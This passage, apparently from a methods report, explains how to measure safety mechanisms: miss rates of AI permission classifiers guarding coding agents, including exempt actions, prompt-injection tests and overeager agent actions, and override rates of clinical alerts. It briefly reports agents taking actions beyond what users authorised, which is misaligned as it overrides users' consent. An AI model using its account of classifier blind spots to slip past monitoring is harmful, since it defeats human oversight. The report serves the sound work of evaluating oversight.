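Sampling allowed actions to estimate misses works badly when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 reviewed actions are dangerous. At the two-stage error rates, the classifier would allow about 99,500 actions, including 17 dangerous ones. A sample of 1,000 allowed actions would most likely contain none of the 17. If the judge finds no dangerous actions in a sample of *n*, their true share among allowed actions could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.3%, or nearly 300 misses. Since the classifier caught 83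 dangerous actions, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 22% to 100%.

It helps to sample more heavily where misses are likely. The first stage of the classifier gives a good indication of where that is.

| Decision | Actions | Of which dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|
| First stage did not flag | 91,415 | 6.6 |
| First stage flagged, second stage released | 8,102 | 10.4 |
| Both stages blocked | 483 | 83.0 |

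About 60% of the misses are among the 8,102 actions on which the stages disagreed. Misses there are 18 times as common as among the actions that the first stage never flagged. A judge who examined all 8,102 would find about 10 of them. The analyst then has to weight each group by how thinly it was sampled:

estimated misses = sum over groups of (actions in the group ÷ actions sampled) × misses found

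If the judge also examines 1,000 of the 91,415 unflagged actions and finds one miss, that miss represents about 91 misses in the full group. This estimate is very uncertain, but leaving the group out would mean assuming it contains no misses.

Because of this difficulty, developers usually also test on collections of known dangerous cases. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations, so they measured sensitivity on synthetic ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions resulting from three kinds of prompt injection attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Across all the kinds of attack they tested, including deletion and tampering with data, it denied 90.2%. They add that many of the extra misses were not serious, which may be right, but a reader would want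 an independent judge to decide that.

### Misses by the classifier and by the whole system

A safety system can miss a dangerous action because its classifier reviews the action and fails to flag it, or because the system exempts the action from review. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of miss in Claude Code's auto mode. Its test, AmPermBench, has 128 requests that are clear in purpose but vague in scope, such as a request to cancel a user's old computing jobs when colleagues have similar ones. For each request, fixed rules determine which targets the user has authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a second AI model judged each against the rules.

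| Actions | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, missed | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewed by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Exempt from review (93) | 0 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| Whole system (253) | 27 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

An engineer who wants to improve the classifier needs the 70.3% miss rate, but a user who wants to know how much protection auto mode gave in this test needs the 81.0% rate (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). Including the exempt actions raises the miss rate. It also lowers the false positive rate, because 42 of those actions were harmless and the classifier could not block them.

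As Ji and colleagues stress, these rates do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, while Anthropic used actions from ordinary work. The rates also depend on the mix of tasks. One of the test's four task families, deleting old stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the system's miss rate would be 64%.

The judge was fairly reliable. A human checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. Though the study is careful, its false positive rate for the task of restarting services uses the wrong denominator. The paper reports 29.5%, which is 13 wrongly blocked actions out of all 44, but the rate among the 40 harmless actions is 32.5%.

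The same classifier has missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data, 17% of real overeager actions and 70% of the reviewed dangerous actions in AmPermBench. It also missed 11% of the dangerous commands in a later trial that compared it with people. A miss rate depends on the set of cases tested, so anyone who publishes one should describe that set alongside it.

### Keeping a version log

Ji and colleagues tested one model in April 2026 and warn that Anthropic may change the classifier between versions. Any trigger rate may likewise hold only for the version of the mechanism that was measured. A version log lists the date of each change that could affect the number of triggers. It should cover changes to rules and thresholds, the model behind a classifier, exemptions, default settings and any outside data the rules depend on.

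Thresholds can greatly affect the share of alerts that are false alarms. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a systematic review of pharmacy software, describes an alert for patients with poor kidney function. False alarms made up 32% of its alerts, but only 0.5% a year after its designers had given each drug its own cut-off, so precision rose from 68% to 99.5%. If the pharmacists dismissed fewer alerts afterwards, a reader without the log might have thought they had become more careful.

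Logs should include default settings because they affect how many people use the mechanism. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode became the built-in starting mode on every plan in version 2.1.283, having previously been the starting mode only on some. Denials could rise after that release simply because more people use auto mode's classifier.

In a test, researchers can avoid the problem by using a fixed version. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, used Claude Code 2.1.206 for its original runs. Claude Opus 5, a model that came out later, did not work with that version, so the researchers ran it on 2.1.220 and marked the affected runs in the data they released. This is a sensible way to handle an exception, because readers can exclude those runs if they suspect the newer version influenced the results.

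### Replaying old cases and running silent trials

In a replay, the analyst runs the new trigger logic on stored cases and compares each decision with the old one. Because the cases are the same, a difference in triggers cannot come from a change in activity.

Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that had inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

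Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, of which the old version missed 120. On these proportions, the new version would catch 60 of those 120 and miss about 18 others, for a total of 78 misses. That is fewer misses overall, but a publisher who reported only the two miss rates would hide the 18 attacks that the old version caught and the new one misses. Those 18 should be examined separately because they may have something in common that the developers can fix.

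Replay is also useful before a mechanism goes into service. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes alerts for drugs that conflict with a patient's laboratory results. When the developers first ran the logic on fictitious and real patients, several bugs limited its sensitivity to 76% and caused a false positive rate of 4%. They fixed the bugs and retested the logic until it missed no cases and raised no false alarms. That perfect score is weaker evidence if the developers used the same patients to find the bugs, so Apollo's unseen attacks were a better test.

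Replaying stored cases gives a sound comparison of two versions of a mechanism only up to the first decision on which they differ. If the old version blocked a command that the new version would allow, the agent went on to do something else, and nobody knows what it would have done had the command gone through.

A silent trial avoids part of this problem by using live activity. The new logic runs alongside the old logic and records what it would have blocked, while only the old logic blocks anything. The analyst can then compare how often each version triggers on the same actions.

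An error that is harmless in a silent trial may cause failures once the mechanism is enforced. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares classifiers that decide which permissions an agent should have for a task. One of them, a version of the language model RoBERTa-large, would have withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Claude Haiku. RoBERTa-large is the paper's preferred classifier when the classifier only observes, because its decisions are more precise and the tasks go ahead anyway. If its decisions were enforced, those 21% of tasks would fail. A silent trial also can't measure how often people override the mechanism, because they never see it trigger.

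### Charting the counts

Some changes never reach a version log because nobody knows they happened. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a case at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where software was supposed to suggest a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009 someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but the alert still checked for 40. In February 2013 one of the researchers noticed that the alert failed to appear while demonstrating the software.

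The team then charted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had abruptly begun triggering less often in 2009, then stopped, and resumed in 2011, while similar reminders for children of other ages had continued normally. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake, and had left their values blank, so the rule could never be true.

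The hospital's staff kept a version log by hand, but it showed no change to the lead rule since 2006. There was also an automatic log, but a software fault had made it impossible to reconstruct the order of the changes. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had been. An automatic log is safer than one that depends on people's diligence, provided someone checks that it works.

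Wright and colleagues estimated the damage by fitting a straight line to each alert's daily counts from normal periods, adjusting for weekends, and comparing the actual counts with the line.

| Alert | Cause | Duration | Difference from expected count |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Thyroid test | Changed drug code | Over 3 years | −9,774 |
| Lead test | Conditions added by mistake | 850 days | −176,708 |
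| Chlamydia screening | Software upgrade | A few days | +5,618 |
| Drugs to prevent clotting | Failure of an outside drug database | 19 days | +69,592 |

These are counts of alerts, and one patient can account for several because the same alert can appear each time someone opens the patient's record. The method also uses data from after the fault to estimate what should have happened during it. A hospital trying to catch a fault in progress would have only the earlier data.

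Users quickly reported both surges in alerts but neither of the failures in which alerts went missing. People complain about absurd alerts, such as the upgrade's suggestion that a two-month-old boy have a mammogram, but few notice a reminder that does not appear. The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, who oversee hospital software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced malfunctions; 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, and only 6 from reviews of performance data. The sample was small and not representative, but later work is consistent with the results. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine more cases, including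 both false alerts and missing ones.

When a mechanism triggers rarely, the analyst has to decide how long it can go without triggering before a failure is suspected. If triggers are independent and *m* are expected in a period, the chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, 1,000 agent actions should produce an average of 0.7 denials, and the chance of none is 50%, so seeing none is little evidence of a failure. After 10,000 actions, the expected number is 7 and the chance of none is about 0.1%, so seeing none is a good reason to check whether the reviewer is still working. With a two-stage classifier, the analyst can also chart the first stage's flags, which are far more frequent and would reveal a failure in that stage sooner.

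A check for alerts that had stopped firing would have missed the thyroid alert, because it never stopped completely. Patients who already took amiodarone kept the old drug code, so the alert still appeared for them, and the count fell slowly as patients with the new code replaced them. A better chart would have shown alerts as a share of the patients who were due for a test. But the hospital would have had to identify those patients without relying on the alert's drug code, for instance from pharmacy records. If it had searched for the old code, 40, patients with the new code would have been missing from both the alerts and the number due for a test, and the rate would have looked normal.

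## Measuring how people respond

An analyst can calculate an override rate from just two counts, how often the mechanism triggered and how often people overrode it. To judge whether people decided well, the analyst also needs to know what they saw, how busy they were and whether the mechanism should have triggered. Much of this information is lost unless the software records it at the time.

### The response record

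The table lists what to store for each trigger, with an invented example from a coding agent.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| What the person saw | The command "rm -r build", without a list of the files it would delete | Judging the decision by the information available |
| Who or what answered | A person, at the prompt | Separating people's decisions from standing rules, other models and timeouts |
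| Decision | Approved, and not reversed within 24 hours | Counting overrides, including late ones |
| Time taken | 1.4 seconds | Finding decisions too fast for anyone to have read the prompt |
| Reason | None given | Finding faults in the trigger |
| Reviewer | Developer 0417, 310 earlier sessions | Following one person's decisions over time |
| Workload | 62nd prompt of the day | Checking whether decisions get worse as prompts pile up |

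The first field should include whether the person had to respond. Some hospital alerts are only a line of text beside the order, and a doctor can miss them.

Response times are better evidence of careless review than of careful review. A developer who approves a forty-line script after one second did not read it, but one who takes ten minutes may have been studying the script or doing something else.

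The reasons people give for overriding an alert also need checking. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the reasons on record described the alert as inaccurate, which is useful to whoever maintains the trigger. Other reasons left the matter to someone else, but other staff often could not see them, so a check that a doctor leaves to a colleague may not get done. Before counting "will monitor" as a good reason, an analyst should look in the patient's record for the monitoring.

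### Why an override rate cannot grade people

Ranking people by how often they override works badly, and *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* shows why. The study covered 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function, received by 584 prescribers over three years. The 40 prescribers who had more than 20 alerts each received almost half of all the alerts and overrode 90.5% of the ones they received, while the other 544 had an average override rate of 70%.

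The researchers then compared the 25 heaviest overriders, who overrode 95.0% of their alerts, with less frequent overriders, who overrode 78.9%. They examined the records behind 289 overrides and found that just 29.4% were appropriate. The share was only slightly lower among the heaviest overriders, so retraining those 25 alone would have left most of the inappropriate overrides unaddressed.

People who override drug-interaction alerts unusually often can still be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The hospitals had already screened out many unimportant interaction warnings, so the share might have been higher without that screening.

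### Judging the alert and the response separately

McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*, proposed that reviewers judge both whether the software should have shown each alert and whether the doctor's response was right for the patient. The two judgments give four possible results, which they call success, non-adherence, justifiable override and unintended adverse consequence. The last occurs when a wrong alert leads to a wrong response, such as stopping a drug that the patient needs.

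The researchers tested the framework on 487 alerts about drugs for patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The totals in this table come from HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a news report on the study. If one of the four inner cells, here called *u*, is known, the other three can be calculated from the totals.

| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
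| Alert appropriate | Success: 309 + *u* | Non-adherence: 82 − *u* | 391 |
| Alert inappropriate | Justifiable override: 96 − *u* | Unintended adverse consequence: *u* | 96 |
| Total | 405 | 82 | 487 |

*Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury* (McCoy, 2010), a dissertation on kidney-injury alerts at Vanderbilt University's hospital, describes unintended adverse consequences as rare. So *u*, the number of them among the 82 inappropriate responses, is probably small, and most of the 82 were probably non-adherence. If *u* is zero, the doctors responded appropriately to 309 of the 391 warranted alerts, or 79%.

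The override rate gives a much worse impression. Doctors initially overrode 400 of the 487 alerts, or 82%. Only 96 alerts were unwarranted, so doctors overrode at least 304 warranted alerts, far more than the 82 responses that the reviewers faulted. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Doctors changed or stopped 228 of the drugs within 24 hours. Only 87 alerts had not been overridden, so at least 141 of these changes came after an initial override. Some may have been unrelated to the alert, but many doctors probably dismissed it while they were busy ordering and adjusted the drug later. Counting responses after 24 hours would give an override rate of 53% instead of 82%.

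In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) used the same framework in a Seoul hospital's emergency department. They filled in every cell and added a column for responses they could not judge.

| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate | Undecided | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert appropriate | 13 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
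| Alert inappropriate | 340 | 8 | 6 | 354 |
| Total | 353 | 23 | 6 | 382 |

The reviewers found 92.4% of the responses appropriate. If overriding an unwarranted alert is always appropriate, a doctor who overrode all 382 alerts without reading any would have scored 92.7%, so the overall percentage can't be used to judge whether doctors paid attention. The top row is more informative because it shows that the doctors responded appropriately to 13 of the 28 warranted alerts, or 46%, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 64%.

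Park and colleagues sampled 200 alerts that the hospital's log recorded as overridden and 182 that it recorded as not overridden. The alert was warranted in 7.0% of the overridden cases and 7.7% of the others. Judging by the log alone, doctors changed their orders about as readily for unwarranted alerts as for warranted ones, so the log's override records did not help identify good decisions.

These percentages do not describe the whole hospital, because the researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. They also counted an alert as relevant only if it had helped the doctor, so a correct warning could count against the software because a doctor ignored it. A reviewer should decide whether a trigger was warranted before learning what the person did.

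### What clinical studies have found

Most clinical studies evaluate only the overrides. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covered three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the alert types in the study, about 60% of overrides were appropriate.

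That average combines very different rates for different types of alert. Overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate 98% of the time, so the hospital should first examine what triggers those alerts. For alerts that suggested a different drug because of poor kidney function, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate, so the hospital should ask why prescribers rejected good advice.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies published between 2000 and 2019. All were observational, and they included six retrospective, five cross-sectional and five prospective studies. The average override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that judges found appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The table lists the review's ranges by alert type alongside the results of Nanji and colleagues.

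| Alert | Override rate | Appropriate overrides | Appropriate overrides, Nanji and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% | 96.5% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% | 62% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% | – |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% | 2.2% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% | 26.4% |

The review's ranges are only approximate. Its range for appropriate overrides of kidney alerts starts far above the 2.2% found by Nanji and colleagues, even though the review includes their study and lists another at 12%. For drug interactions, the range goes up to 95%, but the highest share of appropriate overrides in the review's list of results is 84%. The review also gives the Nanji study an overall override rate of 46.2%, while the study itself reports 73.3%. The 73.3% covers three types of alert, so the lower figure may include other types.

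Even with these errors, the review's data on kidney alerts show how poorly an override rate predicts the quality of decisions. In an intensive care study from 2016 and 2017, prescribers overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and 87.5% of the overrides were appropriate. Another, from 2009 to 2011, found a lower override rate, 74.4%, but only 27% of those overrides were appropriate.

Because these studies leave out acceptances, they cannot show how often people follow bad advice. A hospital where doctors obeyed every alert, including the wrong ones, would have no inappropriate overrides. Anyone judging how people respond should sample both overrides and acceptances, and weight the results if the two are sampled at different rates.

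### Choosing and checking the judges

The judges in these studies were mostly pharmacists and doctors, sometimes with nurses. They usually wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and their own clinical experience, and revised the criteria until everyone agreed. For the kidney-injury alerts, McCoy used nephrologists (kidney specialists). Specialists are good judges of what a patient needed, but someone who does the job under review, such as an emergency doctor, may know better what a colleague could reasonably have noticed at the time.

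Blinding means hiding information that could bias a judge. McCoy's dissertation includes a written protocol for judging alerts and a browser script for staff who had to review charts blind. For most mechanisms, judges shouldn't see the person's decision when they judge the trigger, or the outcome when they judge the decision. A judge who knows that a patient later bled will find it hard to call the override reasonable. Judges also shouldn't see the name or seniority of the person who made the decision, particularly if they work in the same building.

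Two judges should assess at least a sample of the cases independently. The percentage on which they agree can flatter them, because judges who both say "appropriate" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In McCoy and colleagues' study, the reviewers agreed on 85% of the alerts and 78% of the responses. If each had called about 80% of the alerts appropriate, in line with the final verdicts, they would have agreed on 68% by chance, and kappa would be 0.53. For the responses, the same calculation gives a chance agreement of 72% and a kappa of 0.22. Park and colleagues found a similar gap, with a kappa of 0.47 for alerts and 0.28 for responses.

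In both hospitals, reviewers found it harder to agree about people's responses than about the software. McCoy's reviewers disagreed on about 107 responses, more than the 82 they ruled inappropriate. The final 17% therefore depends heavily on how they settled their disagreements, and another pair of nephrologists might have reached a quite different figure. A publisher should report how often reviewers agreed before discussing the cases and how many cases were disputed.

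The studies in the 2020 review report much higher kappas, from 0.79 to 0.97. Detailed criteria probably account for much of the difference, since judges can agree more easily on whether a case fits a written rule than on whether a doctor acted sensibly. A high kappa is evidence that the judges applied their rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules were good.

### A proposed measure of alert fatigue

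Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue but rarely measure it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, a 2026 review of 22 systematic reviews, Ray, Wilson and colleagues looked for definitions of alert fatigue that researchers could apply to data. Twelve of the reviews reported the number of alerts, and ten reported the override rate. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate, and only two reported response times. Even these counts are too high, because they include measures that a review set out to collect but never found.

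Only one of the 22 reviews gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. More alerts may cause fatigue, but their number is a poor measure of it. By that definition, a doctor who gets 50 alerts a day and reads them all is more fatigued than one who gets 10 and ignores them all.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other influences on people's attention. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. This measure improves on counting alerts because it requires someone to judge whether responses were appropriate. But using a single rate for all alerts is a problem, as simple arithmetic shows.

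Suppose 10% of alerts are warranted, and doctors respond appropriately to 60% of the warranted alerts and 95% of the unwarranted ones. The table shows what happens if the hospital improves the trigger, and if the doctors stop reading alerts and override them all.

| Situation | Precision | Appropriate, warranted alerts | Appropriate, unwarranted alerts | Appropriate, all alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
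| Baseline | 10% | 60% | 95% | 91.5% |
| Better trigger, same doctors | 50% | 60% | 95% | 77.5% |
| Same trigger, doctors override everything | 10% | 0% | 100% | 90.0% |

When the trigger improves, the overall rate falls by 14 percentage points, and the hospital might conclude that its doctors are fatigued even though their behaviour has not changed. The rate falls by only 1.5 points when the doctors stop reading altogether, and with the figures from Seoul it would rise slightly. Controlling for precision would prevent the mistaken conclusion about fatigue, but the rate would still barely reflect that the doctors had stopped reading.

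The solution is to track separately how often doctors follow warranted alerts. In this example, that rate stays at 60% when the trigger improves and drops to zero when the doctors stop reading. Tracking it takes a lot of reviewing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45%, at the usual 5% significance level, judges would need about 170 warranted alerts from each period. If only 10% of alerts are warranted, they would have to review about 1,700 alerts per period to find that many. The measure also requires a baseline from before the fatigue set in, which a hospital may not have if its alerts have been mostly wrong since it installed them.

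### Approvals and rejections in Claude Code

AI companies have published response rates for coding agents, but so far they have not published the judgements needed to interpret them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The figure in its August account was the 97% mentioned earlier. Both figures are override rates.

The rejection rate fell from 7% to 3% between the two accounts. Users may have become less vigilant, the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable commands, or different people may have been using the program. Anthropic does not say what period or which users either figure covers. Wider use of standing permissions should, if anything, have lowered the approval rate, because such permissions remove prompts that users would nearly always have approved.

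According to the August account, users approved 97% of Claude Code's commands but rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more than individual commands. The rejection rate does show that users are willing to say no to the program, so a habit of approving everything doesn't explain why they approve so many commands.

But the contrast does not show that users neglect the commands. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. A user may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong database. A command is usually a small step in work the user has already requested, so there should be less to object to.

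Nobody has published how many of the commands or plans deserved rejection, so the 97% could reflect either careful or careless users. An independent judge could help show which by reviewing random samples of approved and rejected commands. Tests with planted dangerous commands, covered in a later section, address the question more directly.

### Interruptions and experience

A user can also supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting, without answering prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

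Anthropic suggests that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* presents the same data under a heading that says experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but more than nine in ten turns still go uninterrupted.

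The change of mode could itself produce some of the increase. Automatic approval removes the prompt where users could say no, so a user who dislikes what the agent is doing has to interrupt. Assuming that sessions in both modes have the same number of turns, the move from 20% to 40% automatic approval could explain the whole increase only if users interrupted 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in others. That difference is very large, so something else probably contributes. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

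Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. To find out whether experience changes behaviour, an analyst would have to follow the same users from their first sessions.

People may interrupt an AI for reasons other than danger. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. To measure safety decisions, an analyst would have to count only the interruptions that stopped a harmful action.

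Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This decline is consistent with the higher interruption rate of experienced users, because the decline is measured per session in one group over time, while the interruption rate is measured per turn and compared across users with different levels of experience. The two findings would seem to conflict if reported without their units.

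When Anthropic supplies only the model and a customer builds the agent, Anthropic has no log of prompts, so it had Claude read individual actions and estimate whether a person was involved. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Staff checked the labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the percentages as upper limits. They also measure only whether a person was present, not whether that person reviewed anything.

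### Decisions that standing permissions remove

A standing permission is a rule that approves actions in advance, such as "allow every command that starts with python". It reduces the number of prompts and also changes the override rate, even if the user's judgement stays the same.

Suppose a developer's agent proposes 100 commands a day, 90 of which run Python. The developer approves all 90 and 7 of the other 10. The next day the developer creates a standing permission for Python, and nothing else changes.

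| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved by the developer | 97 | 7 |
| Refused by the developer | 3 | 3 |
| Approved by the rule | 0 | 90 |
| Override rate | 97% | 70% |

The developer now looks much more selective, although the same 97 commands run. Anyone comparing the two days also needs the third row, which shows that a person now considers only 10 of the 100 commands.

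By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing shell commands without a prompt, and nearly all of them had made it a broad one. Of all active command-line users, 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that can run arbitrary code, which Anthropic regards as practically equivalent. About 62% of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that users still see, so those sessions contribute little or nothing to it.

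An analyst should count actions approved by a person, by a standing rule and by another model separately. Creating a standing rule is also a decision, and probably a more important one than any single approval, so the log should record who created the rule, when, what it covers and how many actions it has allowed. Judges should include some of those actions in their samples, because a developer who allows Python in order to run one harmless script also allows any Python code the agent writes later.

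## Separating the trigger's effect from the human response

A developer's override rate can fall from 97% to 70% after they create a standing permission, even if they judge every command as they did before. A new threshold, a better classifier or a change in the work can have a similar effect, because each changes the mix of triggers that people see. Once a judge has assessed a sample of triggers, simple algebra can separate the effect of this mix from the effect of people's responses. Finding out why people responded as they did is harder and usually takes an experiment.

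### One rate, three unknowns

Every trigger on which a person decides is either warranted or unwarranted, so the override rate is a weighted average of two other rates:

override rate = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *p* is the precision, *m* is the share of warranted triggers that people override, and *d* is the share of unwarranted triggers that they override. Reviewers who overrode every unwarranted trigger and no warranted ones would have an *m* of 0 and a *d* of 1, so their override rate would be 1 − *p*.

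The table shows two imaginary hospitals with 1,000 alerts each.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision, *p* | 10% | 50% |
| Share of warranted alerts overridden, *m* | 20% | 80% |
| Share of unwarranted alerts overridden, *d* | 95% | 95% |
| Warranted alerts overridden | 20 of 100 | 400 of 500 |
| Unwarranted alerts overridden | 855 of 900 | 475 of 500 |
| Override rate | 87.5% | 87.5% |

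Hospital A needs a better trigger. Its doctors follow most of the warranted alerts, even though there are nine times as many false ones. Hospital B has much better alerts, but its doctors override 400 warranted ones, 20 times as many as Hospital A's doctors do. A regulator who saw only the override rates would have no reason to treat the hospitals differently.

A reader who knows the precision as well can at least put a lower limit on *m*. If *r* is the override rate, then

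*m* ≥ 1 − (1 − *r*) ÷ *p*

because people cannot have accepted more warranted triggers than they accepted in total. Hospital B's doctors accepted only 12.5% of their alerts, and half of the alerts were warranted, so they must have overridden at least 75% of the warranted ones. For Hospital A the formula gives a negative number, which rules nothing out.

### Finding the unknowns with a sample

To find all three unknowns, an independent judge assesses a random sample of the overridden triggers and another of the accepted ones. Let *a* be the share of sampled overrides in which the trigger was warranted, and *b* the same share among the sampled acceptances. The override rate *r* comes from the full log. Then

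*p* = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

*m* = *r* × *a* ÷ *p*

*d* = *r* × (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

At Hospital A, 20 of the 875 overridden alerts were warranted, so *a* is 2.3%, compared with 45.7% at Hospital B. A judge who read 200 overrides from each hospital would find about 5 warranted alerts at Hospital A and 91 at Hospital B, so even a small sample is enough to tell the hospitals apart.

Estimating *m* more precisely requires reading more cases. If the judge finds 5 warranted alerts among 200 overrides at Hospital A, the 95% interval for *m* runs from roughly 10% to 40%. Reading 1,000 overrides would narrow it to about 14% to 27%. The additional cases should be overrides, because they make up most of the log and few of them involved warranted alerts.

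The judge needs both samples, because overrides alone give *a* but not *p*, *m* or *d*. A hospital that knows only that 2.3% of its overridden alerts were warranted cannot tell whether its doctors overrode a fifth of the warranted alerts or nearly all of them.

### Splitting a change over time

Demographers have long had a similar problem with death rates. A town with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger town, even if its residents are healthier at every age. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a difference into a part due to the mix of ages and a part due to the death rates at each age. Mori, Sugano and colleagues (2011) call the method "components of a difference between two rates" in *A Note on the Decomposition Technique of Economic Indices*.

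For override rates, warranted and unwarranted triggers take the place of the age groups. Suppose a company improves its trigger and gets these figures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision, *p* | 20% | 50% |
| Share of warranted triggers overridden, *m* | 30% | 40% |
| Share of unwarranted triggers overridden, *d* | 90% | 90% |
| Override rate | 78% | 65% |

The trigger's part is the change in precision multiplied by the difference between the average *m* and the average *d*:

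(0.50 − 0.20) × (0.35 − 0.90) = −0.165

The people's part is the change in each response rate, weighted by the average share of triggers to which it applies:

0.35 × (0.40 − 0.30) + 0.65 × (0.90 − 0.90) = +0.035

The published override rate fell by 13 percentage points. The change in the trigger lowered it by 16.5 points and the change in people's responses raised it by 3.5, so the rate improved even though people's decisions got worse. For every 1,000 triggers, people used to override 60 warranted ones and now override 200. If they still overrode 30% of warranted triggers, that number would be 150, so the other 50 come from the change in their responses.

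Using averages is a convention. With the old response rates, the trigger's part would be −18 points and the people's part +5. With the new rates, they would be −15 and +2. The 3-point difference arises because the trigger and the responses changed together, and Kitagawa's method divides it equally between them. A publisher who gives *p*, *m* and *d* for both periods lets readers divide it differently.

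### People adapt to the trigger

The main objection to this split is that it doesn't show what caused a change. It treats precision and people's responses as independent, but people learn from the triggers they get. The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond more slowly to alarms, or ignore them, after many false ones. If a hospital removes most of its false alarms and its doctors start reading alerts again, the split attributes the improvement in their responses to the doctors, even though the better trigger caused it.

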